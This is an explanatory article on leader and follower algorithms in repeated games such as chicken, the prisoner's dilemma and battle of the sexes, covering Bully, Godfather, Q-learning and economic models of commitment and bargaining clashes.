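# When two leader algorithms meet in repeated games, and when leading pays more than following

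## What are leader and follower algorithms?

Leader and follower algorithms are two kinds of program for playing repeated games, in which the same players play the same game many times and see each other's past moves. A follower observes the other player's behaviour and learns which reply earns it the most. A leader assumes the other player will adapt, so it fixes its own play or a rule for rewarding and punishing the other player. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002, usually cited as 2001) drew this distinction. Leaders tend to do well against followers, but they run into trouble when two leaders aim for different outcomes.

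Littman and Stone worked at AT&T Labs and had auctions in mind, particularly the US Federal Communications Commission's sales of radio spectrum, where the law treats open agreement between bidders as collusion. Bidders could still signal through their bids. *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, a set of slides by Stone and Littman on the same work, gives an example. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million, while A and B compete for licence 63. B then bids $1.1 million on licence 37 and, at the same time, $13,000,037 on licence 63. The last digits of the larger bid refer to licence 37, so A can infer, without B saying anything, that B will hurt A there if A keeps competing for licence 63.

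### Repeated games and their payoffs

The simplest two-player game is a table of payoffs. One player picks a row i and the other simultaneously picks a column j. The row player then receives M₁(i, j) and the column player receives M₂(i, j). In the repeated version, they play the same game every round, and each tries to get the highest average payoff. Unlike in a single round, a move can change what the other player does later, so players can make threats and promises through their moves alone.

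Four games recur in this subject. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first. The first three games use Littman and Stone's numbers, with "cooperate" as the first action and "defect" as the second. In battle of the sexes, the actions are two places to spend the evening.

| Game | Both play first action | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both play second action | Security level |
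|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 / 3 | 1.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 1.5 | 1 / 1 | 1.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Assurance | 3 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 0.75 |

A best response is the play that earns the most against a given behaviour of the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the best response is to do the opposite of what the other player does. In assurance, the best response is to match the other player, so cooperating is best as long as the other player cooperates more than half the time.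 Matching is also best in battle of the sexes, but the players disagree about where to spend the evening. Each wants the other to give way, but would rather give way than spend the evening alone.

The security level in the last column is the average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In chicken, always cooperating guarantees 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma and assurance, always defecting guarantees 1. In battle of the sexes, no single action guarantees anything, because the other player might always go to the other place. But a player who goes to its own favourite place with probability 1/4 and to the other place with probability 3/4 averages 0.75 whatever the other player does.

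### Followers

The oldest follower is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes it as a loop in which the player starts with a model of the opponent's strategy, then repeatedly plays the best response to that model, observes the opponent's move and updates the model. The model is a tally of the opponent's past moves. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock twice, paper twice and scissors once, fictitious play assumes the opponent chooses at random with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and so plays paper next. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) uses a version that keeps a separate tally for each possible outcome of the previous round. This version can detect a pattern like "defects only after I defect", which a single tally would reduce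 to an overall rate of defection.

Q-learning does without a model of the other player. It stores a number Q(x, i) for every action i in every situation x, an estimate of what that action will bring in over time, and after each round it moves the number part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(x, i) ← (1 − α) Q(x, i) + α (r + γ max Q(y, i′))

Here r is the payoff just received, y is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions i′ available there. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and γ sets how much future payoffs count. The learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

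What counts as a "situation" matters a good deal. Littman and Stone tested Q0, a memoryless learner that treats every round as the same situation, and Q1, a learner with one step of memory that distinguishes situations by its own previous action.

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best response to an opponent that never changes. But both methods treat the other player's behaviour as fixed, which is false when that player is also adapting. Shoham and colleagues use a small game to show how this assumption can hurt a player. The row player chooses Up or Down, and Down gives it a higher payoff whatever the column player does. If the column player goes Left, the row player gets 2 from Down and 1 from Up; if the column player goes Right, it gets 4 from Down and 3 from Up. But a column player who adapts will answer a steady Down with Left and a steady Up with Right. A row player who always plays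 Down therefore ends up with 2 a round, when it could get 3 by always playing Up. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching cannot be separated once more than one player adapts.

### Leaders: Bully and Godfather

A leader algorithm tries to teach the other player. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) defines a leader by its target solution, which is the joint play it tries to bring about, and by retaliation that ensures the other player gains nothing by departing from that solution. Littman and Stone's two original leaders have different targets, and only one of them retaliates.

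Bully is the simpler one. For each of its own actions i it works out the follower's best response, j*(i), and then it plays for ever the action that pays best once the follower has responded:

i* = argmaxᵢ M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = argmaxⱼ M₂(i, j)

If the follower has two equally good replies, Bully assumes it will choose the one that is worse for Bully. In chicken, Bully gets 3.5 by defecting, because the follower will then cooperate, and only 1.5 by cooperating, because the follower will then defect. It therefore defects in every round, whatever the follower does. In battle of the sexes, it chooses its preferred place and gets 3. In assurance, it cooperates because the follower will then cooperate too, and both get 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower defects against either action, so Bully does best by defecting too, which gets it 1. Economists call this kind of player a Stackelberg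 leader, after the model of a firm that moves first and lets its rivals adjust.

Godfather makes the opponent what Littman and Stone call an offer it can't refuse. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels and plays its own half in the first round. In each later round, it plays its half again if the other player played the other half in the previous round. Otherwise, it plays whatever holds the other player down to its security level.

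In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A follower with enough memory should cooperate, because steady cooperation gets it 3 a round. Alternating between defection and cooperation gets it 5 and then 0, an average of 2.5, and constant defection settles at 1. In chicken, the same rule can also hurt Godfather, because the punishment is to defect. If the other player is defecting too, Godfather gets 1 in a round where it could have had 1.5 by giving in.

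In battle of the sexes, Godfather's original rule lets it demand either meeting place, because going to either one together gives both players more than their security level of 0.75. *Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) describes a later version by Littman and Stone, which aims for the solution that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their security levels. The solution can involve alternating between outcomes. With the payoffs above, always meeting at one player's favourite place scores 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56. Taking turns gives each player 2 on average and scores 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, so this Godfather would aim to take turns. Littman and Stone also showed that a computer can efficiently find stable strategies of this threat-based kind for any two-player repeated game.

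The name "Bully" refers to two different algorithms. Littman and Stone's Bully repeats one action and never punishes. Crandall's 2014 Bully works much more like Godfather. It lists target solutions that a follower with one round of memory could be brought to accept, and picks the one that gives Bully the highest payoff. Each target is either a single joint action or a cycle of two. Bully then tracks how much the other player has gained by deviating from the target, and punishes until that total is back to zero.

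The two versions of Bully have the same target in chicken but different targets in the prisoner's dilemma. There, the second Bully would earn most from a cycle in which the other player always cooperates and Bully defects every second round. This would give Bully an average of 4 and the other player 1.5, still above the security level of 1. But a follower that remembers only the last round cannot be held to that cycle, so Crandall leaves it out, and the best remaining target is mutual cooperation at 3 each. The first Bully therefore always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, while the second cooperates and punishes defection, so a tournament result for "Bully" means little without knowing which version played. Crandall's Godfather, which uses the product formula, has the same target in this game as Crandall's Bully.

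The distinction between leading and following is also not sharp. Crandall and Goodrich, who call leaders "teachers", base it on information about the other player's payoffs, which teachers use and followers generally ignore. Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, find this insufficient. Any fixed strategy, even an arbitrary one, forces an adaptive opponent to adjust to it. A Q-learner with a low learning rate changes so slowly that it partly leads, and Godfather reacts to the other player's moves as a follower would. They also describe a game in which the column player gets 0 whatever happens. Nobody can lead that player by being stubborn or making threats, because it has no preference between outcomes. These objections are fair, but they concern borderline cases, and the two terms are still useful for distinguishing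 algorithms as different as Bully and a fast Q-learner.

### What leaders earn from followers

Littman and Stone tested the idea by pairing Bully and Godfather with their two Q-learners in chicken, the prisoner's dilemma, assurance and deadlock, a game in which cooperating gives the best payoff whatever the other player does. They ran each pairing 100 times, with 30,000 rounds per match. They scored only the last 5,000 rounds, so the results show where play settled and exclude payoffs from earlier learning. The learners chose at random in one round out of ten.

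The table gives the average payoff per round to the player named first.

| Game | Q0 with Q0 | Q1 with Q1 | Bully with Q0 | Bully with Q1 | Godfather with Q0 | Godfather with Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.45 | 2.87 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.81 |

Chicken suits Bully, which earned about 3.4 against either learner. It would have earned 3.5 if the learners never moved at random, but in one round in twenty the learner defected by accident and both players got 1. The learner earned only about 1.5. Two memoryless learners averaged about 2.5, but results varied widely between runs, because usually one of them happened to end up defecting for 3.5 while the other gave in for 1.5. Two learners with memory averaged 2.87, which surprised Littman and Stone. Their preliminary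 explanation was a cycle, repeating every few dozen rounds, in which the learners cooperate, try defection, find that the gain soon disappears, and return to cooperating.

The prisoner's dilemma reverses the ranking of the leaders. Bully defects, the learners defect in response, and Bully earns no more than the learners earn against each other. Godfather earned 2.95 with the one-step learner, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation, but only 1.38 with the memoryless one. The memoryless learner has no record of its own last move, so it cannot connect a low payoff with the defection that caused it, and Godfather's threat doesn't work on it. In the assurance game, Godfather again does better with the one-step learner than with the memoryless one. Bully keeps cooperating in that game, which doesn't require its partner to have memory, and earns 2.85 with both learners.

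These results strongly favor leading, but only in a narrow setting. The games are tiny and symmetric, Bully and Godfather know the other player's payoffs exactly, and every opponent is a Q-learner, the kind of opponent both were designed for. Littman and Stone reported no matches between leaders, though they noted that two Bullies in chicken would be stuck in mutual defection. They also noted that a follower can benefit by convincing a leader that it is too slow-witted to be worth threatening. They wrote that it is not clear which role a player should adopt against an unknown opponent, and suggested that it might mix the two depending on how the opponent behaves.

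## What happens when two fixed leaders meet?

Matches between two fixed leaders are easy to work out on paper because neither side learns. In some games two leaders do as well as any pair could, but in others they hold each other below the security level, so each would have earned more by playing safe and ignoring the other.

### Two Bullies

The 2001 version of Bully never changes its action, so two copies play the same round over and over. The table shows the outcome each Bully is designed to reach, the actions the two actually play, and their payoffs.

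| Game | Row Bully's target | Column Bully's target | What they play | Payoff to each | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Row defects, column cooperates | Column defects, row cooperates | Both defect | 1 | 1.5 |
| Battle of the sexes | Both at row's favourite place | Both at column's favourite place | Each at its own favourite | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
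| Assurance | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | 3 | 1 |

In chicken, neither Bully gives way, so both get 1 a round, although either could have guaranteed itself 1.5 by always cooperating. Two Bullies do worse in battle of the sexes, where they never choose the same option and so get nothing.

Two Bullies also end up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but this isn't a clash, because both are aiming for that outcome. Each earns 1, which equals the security level. Littman and Stone's Q-learners earned only about 0.2 more against each other, and most of that difference came from their random moves. Crandall's later version of Bully aims for mutual cooperation in this game, so two copies of it would earn 3 each. In assurance, even the 2001 Bully gets 3 against itself, the highest payoff in the game.

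Two Bullies conflict only if they target different joint actions. Each then plays its part of its own target, and together they can produce an outcome that neither wanted. If they target the same joint action, they both play their part and reach it, even if it is a poor one.

Two leaders usually have different targets because their interests are opposed, but this can also happen when their interests are the same. Suppose two players earn 3 each by meeting at either of two places, and nothing if they miss each other. Bully's formula gives both places the same value. If one Bully breaks the tie in favour of the first place and the other in favour of the second, they will never meet.

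Two leaders can also clash when only one of them is greedy. In the game that Shoham and colleagues used to show the value of teaching, the row player earns more in any single round by playing Down but does better in the long run by playing Up. Knobbout and Vreeswijk give payoffs for both players. If the row player plays Up, the column player gets 0 from Left and 2 from Right; if the row player plays Down, the column player gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right. A Bully in the row seat plays Up because the column player's best response is Right, which would pay the row player 3. A Bully in the column seat plays Left because the row player's best response is always Down, which would pay the column player 1. Two short-sighted players would reach Down and Left anyway. Together, the two Bullies play Up and Left, which pays the row player 1 and the column player 0, below their security levels of 2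 and 2/3.

Tests on a wide range of games agree with this arithmetic. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), Powers and Shoham ran matches of 200,000 rounds on games from GAMUT, a program that generates many standard types of game, and averaged the payoffs over the last 20,000 rounds. Their eleven algorithms included Bully and BullyMixed, a variant that can also commit to a random mix of actions. BullyMixed did well against the learning algorithms, but both Bullies finished near the bottom when they played copies of themselves. The average covers every type of game in the collection, including ones where two Bullies don't clash, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from games like chicken. How much this weakness matters depends on how often a leader will meet another leader. Knobbout and Vreeswijk, who were designing a leader for use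 against followers, question whether such an algorithm needs to do well against itself at all.

### Why neither gives way

When two Bullies meet in chicken, either could end the mutual defection by cooperating, which would raise its own payoff from 1 to 1.5 and the other's from 1 to 3.5. But Bully's formula uses only the payoff tables and ignores the other player's moves, so both keep defecting however long the game lasts. Littman and Stone explain that leaders can do badly against other leaders because each assumes that the other can adapt to it.

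A more flexible player might also hold out for a while. In chicken, a player earns 0.5 points less from a round of mutual defection than from giving way, but 2 points more than from giving way if the other player gives way instead. A player who holds out for 100 rounds and then wins has made up the loss after another 25. Littman and Stone describe two smart players as playing a second game of chicken over who will learn first, with each putting off learning until the last possible moment. Two Bullies never learn, so neither gives way. Economists have modelled the same temptation to hold out for players who can commit themselves at the same time.

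One remedy would be to build every algorithm to fall back on its security strategy whenever it keeps earning too little. This would end the clash in chicken, where the security strategy is to cooperate. But it would also make the algorithm easy to bully, as Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) point out in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*. A player that knows its opponent must secure at least its security level does best in chicken by defecting forever, which earns it the highest payoff in the game.

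### Two Godfathers

Godfather should clash less often than Bully, because its offer has to benefit both players. Littman and Stone expected two Godfathers to cooperate in chicken, unlike two Bullies.

They were right, and the same holds for the other three games in their experiments. In each of those games, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that gives both players more than their security levels, so two Godfathers must choose the same target. In chicken, for instance, a player who gives way gets 1.5, which is no more than its security level, so Godfather's rule excludes that outcome as a target.

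Battle of the sexes has two possible targets, and Godfather's original rule doesn't specify which to choose. If both Godfathers choose the same target, they play it every round. If each chooses its own favourite, they clash, though in a more complicated way than two Bullies do.

In the first round each Godfather goes to its own favourite place and gets 0, and each treats the other's absence as a deviation. A Godfather punishes by going to its own favourite place with probability 3/4 and to the other place with probability 1/4, which holds the other player down to 0.75. When both punish, they sometimes meet, but a meeting doesn't make both of them stop. If they meet at the row player's favourite place, the row Godfather treats this as compliance and returns there for certain. The column Godfather treats it as a deviation and keeps punishing, so they meet again in the next round with probability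 only 1/4.

Over a long match, these rules put each player at its own favourite place in 64% of rounds and each at the other's favourite in 4%. The players meet at the row player's favourite in 16% of rounds and at the column player's favourite in another 16%. Each therefore averages

0.16 × 3 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.64

which is less than the security level of 0.75. Most of the loss comes from rounds in which one Godfather punishes while the other insists on its target. In those rounds the punished player gets 0.75 on average, but the player doing the punishing gets only 0.25.

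Some versions of Godfather are greedier. The one that Powers and colleagues describe chooses the target that is best for itself among those that give the other player at least its security level. In battle of the sexes, two copies would always want different places. In chicken, "at least" allows this Godfather to demand that the other player give way for exactly its security level of 1.5. Two copies both defect, treat each other's defection as a deviation, and punish it with more defection, so they earn 1 each, just like two Bullies.

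Powers and colleagues also let Godfather randomise its own half of the target, which would make two copies clash in the prisoner's dilemma as well. A Godfather that cooperates slightly more than a third of the time, and requires constant cooperation in return, gives the other player just over 1 and itself about 4.3. Two copies can't meet each other's requirement, because each cooperates only about a third of the time after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. Both soon defect in the same round and then defect for ever. Powers and colleagues used this Godfather as only one stage of a larger algorithm, whose later stages let two copies recognise each other and coordinate.

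### Taking turns in the wrong order

Two leaders can avoid conflicting demands by calculating the same fair target. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) laid the basis for the later version of Godfather, which uses the product formula. In battle of the sexes, two copies of this version would both aim to take turns, for an average payoff of 2 each per round.

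In some games, a leader has little choice but to use a cycle. In the offset game, which Crandall included in his tests, one joint action pays 1 to the row player and another pays 1 to the column player. Every other payoff is 0, and so is each player's security level. No single joint action gives both players more than 0, but alternating between the two good ones gives each player an average of 0.5. According to a theorem in Stone and Littman's slides that covers such cases, every repeated game has a stable solution of at least one of three kinds: an equilibrium in which both players get at least their security levels, a single joint action backed by threats, or a fixed sequence of two joint actions backed by threats.

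Crandall and Goodrich, who call the later version Godfather++, list five faults in it, and several of them bear directly on what happens between two leaders:

- It doesn't specify how the players should line up their moves when the target is a cycle, so in some games they may never cooperate.
- Its target may not be unique. The other player may propose and enforce a similar but different target, which Godfather++ cannot learn to accept.
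- Its punishment takes no account of Godfather's own payoff, so revenge can be very costly.
- Its punishments can be longer than necessary, which makes it hard for a learner to tell which of its actions brought the punishment on.
- It needs to know all the payoffs and to observe every action perfectly.

The fault with cycles alone can ruin a match between two otherwise compatible leaders. Suppose two copies of Godfather++ are both set to take turns in battle of the sexes, but each starts with its own preferred place. Crandall and Goodrich report that Godfather++ needs three rounds of punishment in this game. The match then goes as follows.

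| Round | Row player | Column player | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts its cycle at its own favourite place | Starts its cycle at its own favourite place | 0 |
| 2 | Punishes | Punishes | 0.75 |
| 3 | Punishes | Punishes | 0.75 |
| 4 | Punishes | Punishes | 0.75 |
| 5 | Resumes its cycle | Resumes its cycle | 0 |

Round 5 fails for the same reason as round 1. Whether both players restart their cycles or both move on to the next step, they are still one step apart, so either each goes to its own favourite place or each goes to the other's. The pattern repeats every four rounds, and each player gets 2.25 over those rounds, or about 0.56 a round. Although these two leaders have the same fair target, they get less than the two Godfathers with conflicting demands, and less than their security level.

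In the offset game, the same mistake gives both players 0 in every round. The players therefore need a way to agree on the order as well as a shared formula for fairness. Powers and colleagues built a separate stage for this into their algorithm, in which each player picks a sequence and occasionally switches to one that more of the other players are using.

### Bully against Godfather

In chicken, the original Godfather opens by cooperating and gets 1.5, while Bully defects and gets 3.5. From the second round on, Godfather defects as punishment, Bully keeps defecting, and both get 1. Over 100 rounds, Bully averages 1.025 and Godfather 1.005. Bully's better first round puts it only 0.02 ahead on average, and both players do much worse than the 1.5 per round that either could have guaranteed itself.

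Godfather's threat holds Bully to no more than its security level, as intended. But the punishment is meant to change the other player's behaviour, and Bully's behaviour cannot change, so Godfather gives up 0.5 a round and gains nothing from it.

Godfather can lose more by punishing Bully in battle of the sexes. If Godfather's target is its own favourite place, it punishes Bully in every round after the first by going to Bully's favourite place only a quarter of the time. Bully then averages 0.75 and Godfather 0.25, though Godfather could get 1 by always going there. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather loses nothing by punishing, because defecting is also the best response to a player who always defects. Bully gets 5 and Godfather 0 in the first round, and both get 1 afterwards. In assurance, they have the same target and get 3 each.

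These results show why Crandall and Goodrich objected to how much Godfather loses by punishing. They considered this loss minor if the other player eventually learns to cooperate, since the punishment then stops, but they noted that nothing guarantees this. Cooper, Lee and colleagues later tried to reduce the loss in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method looks for the behaviour that gives the punisher the highest payoff while still punishing the other player sufficiently. There is little room for improvement in chicken, which has only two actions. Defecting is the only way to keep the other player down to 1.5, and against a Bully it always lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5.

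### Mistakes between Godfathers that agree

Even two Godfathers with the same target can lose much of what they gain from cooperating if they sometimes make mistakes. In both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat, so two copies keep cooperating unless one makes a mistake.

Suppose the row player defects once by accident. In the next round, the column player copies that defection, while the row player copies the column player's earlier cooperation. The players keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to produce mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If it produces mutual defection, both players keep defecting until a third mistake starts the alternation again.

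To find the long-run average, let ε be the probability that a player does the opposite of what it intended, with mistakes independent of each other. Both players cooperate in the next round if they have just cooperated and neither slips, if exactly one has just cooperated and the one that meant to defect slips, or if both have just defected and both slip. If each of the four outcomes currently has a probability of 1/4, the probability of mutual cooperation in the next round is

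¼ × [(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) + ε²] = ¼

The terms in the brackets always add up to 1. The same calculation applies to the other three outcomes, so the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four. The average payoff is (3 + 1.5 + 3.5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 in chicken and (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 in the prisoner's dilemma, instead of 3.

The rate of mistakes doesn't affect this figure, only how quickly the players approach it. If they make mistakes in 5% of their moves, their expected payoff falls to about 2.4 by the twentieth round. At one mistake per thousand moves, the same decline takes about a thousand rounds, so rare mistakes do little harm in a short match.

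An average of 2.25 is still well above the security level in both games, so two error-prone Godfathers do much better than two Bullies in chicken. The result is worse in the other two games that Littman and Stone used, where Godfather also amounts to tit-for-tat. In assurance, the average falls from 3 to 1.5, which is still above the security level of 1. In deadlock, a player who cooperates alone gets 2 and one who defects alone gets 0, so the average is again 1.5. But cooperating in deadlock guarantees at least 2, so two Godfathers that retaliate for each other's accidents end up below their security level, even though neither ever had a reason to defect.

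The echo arises because tit-for-tat treats a justified punishment as a new offence. Crandall and Goodrich's algorithm SPaM, which both leads and follows, avoids this by recording each player's guilt. A player becomes guilty by profiting from a deviation while the other player is innocent. Punishing a guilty player creates no guilt, so it gives no grounds for retaliation. In tests where 5% of moves went wrong, SPaM's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was nearly 3, including against a copy of itself. Knobbout and Vreeswijk object that the guilt rule has little scientific basis and can make the algorithm's behaviour hard for an opponent to predict. The rule also depends on both players having the same target, and Crandall and Goodrich state that they did not address leaders with different targets.

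## Why commit if the other side may commit too?

Two Bullies hold out against each other because they cannot do anything else. Economists have found several reasons why a player that thinks ahead might still commit, even though it could foresee the clash and avoid it. The oldest version of the problem concerns two firms.

### Two firms that both want to lead

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg took up the problem in 1934, starting from Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model. Two firms sell the same good. The price is a constant, a, minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first earns q₁(a − q₁ − q₂), so its best response is to produce (a − q₂)/2.

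In Cournot's version, the firms choose simultaneously, and each output is a best response to the other. Each firm produces a/3, the price is a/3, and each earns a²/9.

In Stackelberg's model, one firm chooses its quantity, q₁, first. The leader knows that its rival will respond by producing (a − q₁)/2, which leaves a price of (a − q₁)/2. The leader earns q₁(a − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = a/2. The follower then produces a/4, the price is a/4, and the leader earns a²/8 while the follower earns a²/16. But if both firms produce the leader's quantity, total output is a, the price is zero, and neither earns anything.

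Setting a = 12 gives whole numbers.

| Situation | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 4 / 4 | 4 | 16 / 16 |
| One leads, one follows | 6 / 3 | 3 | 18 / 9 |
| One leads, the other keeps its Cournot output | 6 / 4 | 2 | 12 / 8 |
| Both lead | 6 / 6 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

A firm that leads successfully earns only 2 more than in Cournot's version, while a firm that meets another leader earns zero instead of the 9 it could have earned by following. This clash is slightly less harmful than the one between two Bullies in chicken, because zero is also each firm's security level, the most it can guarantee itself when a rival can always flood the market.

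The leader also has to commit to its choice. Once the follower has chosen 3, the leader could raise its profit to 20.25 by cutting its own output from 6 to 4.5. A follower that expected this cut would produce more than 3. The leader's advantage therefore depends on being unable to change its output, and on the follower knowing that it can't.

A player who can commit to a whole algorithm, instead of a single action, can gain much more. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, show how to construct such commitments when the number of rounds is known. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a leader committed to one action gets 1. Following their approach, a leader with 300 rounds to play could announce this plan:

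- for 200 rounds, the leader defects and the follower cooperates;
- for the next 99, both cooperate;
- in the last round, the leader cooperates and the follower may defect;
- if the follower departs from the plan, the leader defects for the rest of the match.

The follower gets 302 points by complying and 300 by defecting throughout, so it complies, and the leader averages about 4.3 points a round. The plan puts the follower's worst rounds first so that the better rounds later give it a reason to keep complying. But if both players announce this plan as leaders, both defect in the first round, each treats the other's defection as a departure from the plan, and both get 1 point a round for the whole match.

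### Schelling on binding oneself

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), examines how a player might bind itself to a choice. It deals with situations where more for one side means less for the other, but both would rather agree than not. Suppose two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, and one of them has to back up. Each driver would back up if certain that the other wouldn't, and both know this, so reasoning about what the other will do is circular.

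Schelling's solution is for one side to give up its freedom to retreat by making retreat worse for itself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows this and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept $16,000.

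Schelling noticed a weakness in this arrangement. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The easier it is for the seller to reach the third party, the weaker this kind of commitment is.

To separate the logic from such practical problems, Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If the two sides talk face to face, the first to make a firm offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, an offer binds its author when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible prices and prevents a sale.

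Two Bullies that commit at the same time are in the same position as the letter writers. Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who still had the power to prevent an accident. A successful commitment leaves that chance with the other side. Bully gives up its own chance without checking whether the other player still has one.

Schelling advises someone who expects a threat to commit first, or to be visibly out of reach before the other side has bound itself to the threat. Both sides can follow this advice, so it can't prevent a stalemate. To reduce the danger, he suggests that two parties whose commitments rest on public reputation can agree to negotiate in secret. A negotiator can also help an opponent reinterpret an earlier promise, so that giving way doesn't look like surrender. But Schelling doesn't estimate how often rational players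 would end up stuck, and without an estimate it is hard to tell whether a clash is a likely result or just a blunder.

### Commitments that may fail

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gives a formal answer. Its key assumption is that players don't know in advance whether their commitments will hold. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model with slightly simpler payoffs, as follows.

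Two players divide a pie of size 1. Both announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player privately learns its penalty for backing down. With probability q the penalty is larger than the whole pie, so the player won't back down; otherwise there is no penalty. The players then decide simultaneously whether to insist or accept the other's offer. If both insist, they get nothing.

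The hope of being the only one stuck is what draws players into conflict. Take q = 0.2, and suppose both players were going to ask for half. One of them asks for 0.65 instead. What happens next depends on who turns out to be stuck:

| Who is stuck | Probability | Payoff to the player asking for 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.575 |
| Only the player asking for 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Only the other player | 0.16 | 0.5 |
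| Both | 0.04 | 0 |

If neither player is stuck with its demand, both back down, take each other's offers, and share what remains. A player who is free to back down does so because it expects 0.41 from accepting and 0.40 from insisting. The greedier demand is worth about 0.55 on average, so an agreement to ask for half each would not last.

Dutta proves that when q is below 1/2, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other) carries some risk of impasse. For any q, there is also an equilibrium in which impasse occurs with probability q², which is 4% when q is 0.2 and 81% when q is 0.9. So players who understand the game perfectly may still make incompatible demands, and they may lose everything more often when their commitment devices work better.

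This result depends on the assumptions about the costs of backing down. Dutta also studies costs that can take any value in a range and that both players learn, almost exactly, before deciding whether to insist. A bigger demand then makes the opponent more likely to hold firm, because the opponent has less to gain by giving in. This drawback eliminates impasse if both players face the same uncertain cost. If their costs are independent, it does so when high costs are likely enough.

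Dutta's example is the dispute between the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand how much the public would care, but rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down. Neither Bully nor Godfather can respond to this kind of information.

### When commitment is cheap and certain

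Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, found that two players can end up in conflict even when their commitments are certain to hold. In their model, each negotiator can either make an irrevocable demand at a small cost or stay flexible and take whatever is left.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, sets out the reasoning, which has two steps. Suppose that two flexible players split the pie equally and that commitment costs 0.01. Committing to half or less is pointless, because a flexible player always does better. So nobody expects a committed opponent to leave as much as half. The second step rules out moderate demands above half. Against a flexible opponent, committing to 0.6 earns 0.59. Committing to the whole pie with probability 0.6, and staying flexible otherwise, earns

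0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.794.

Against an opponent committed to more than half, a demand for 0.6 always causes conflict, while the mixed plan sometimes avoids it. The mixed plan is therefore better in both cases, so the only options left are to demand everything or stay flexible.

This smaller game is much like chicken. In one equilibrium the first player takes everything, in another the second does, and in a third both choose at random. In the third, each player commits with probability 1 − 2c, where c is the cost of committing. At a cost of 0.01 that probability is 98%, so the players clash 96% of the time and each expects a payoff of only 0.01. At a cost of 0.1, they would clash 64% of the time. A lower cost makes clashes more likely because each player has less to lose by trying to commit.

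In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 version, commitments can also fail, with a fixed probability. This removes the two equilibria in which one side gives way. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds with probability 0.9, and the players split the pie equally if both fail.

| | Opponent stays flexible | Opponent tries to take everything |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Try to take everything | 0.94 | 0.085 |

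Trying to commit is now better whatever the opponent does, which turns the chicken-like game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both players try, both succeed 81% of the time, and each expects 0.085, although each could have had 0.5 if neither had tried. If commitments always succeeded, a player facing a committed opponent would do 0.01 better by staying flexible. Here the opponent's commitment might fail, and that small chance is worth more than the 0.01 lost by trying.

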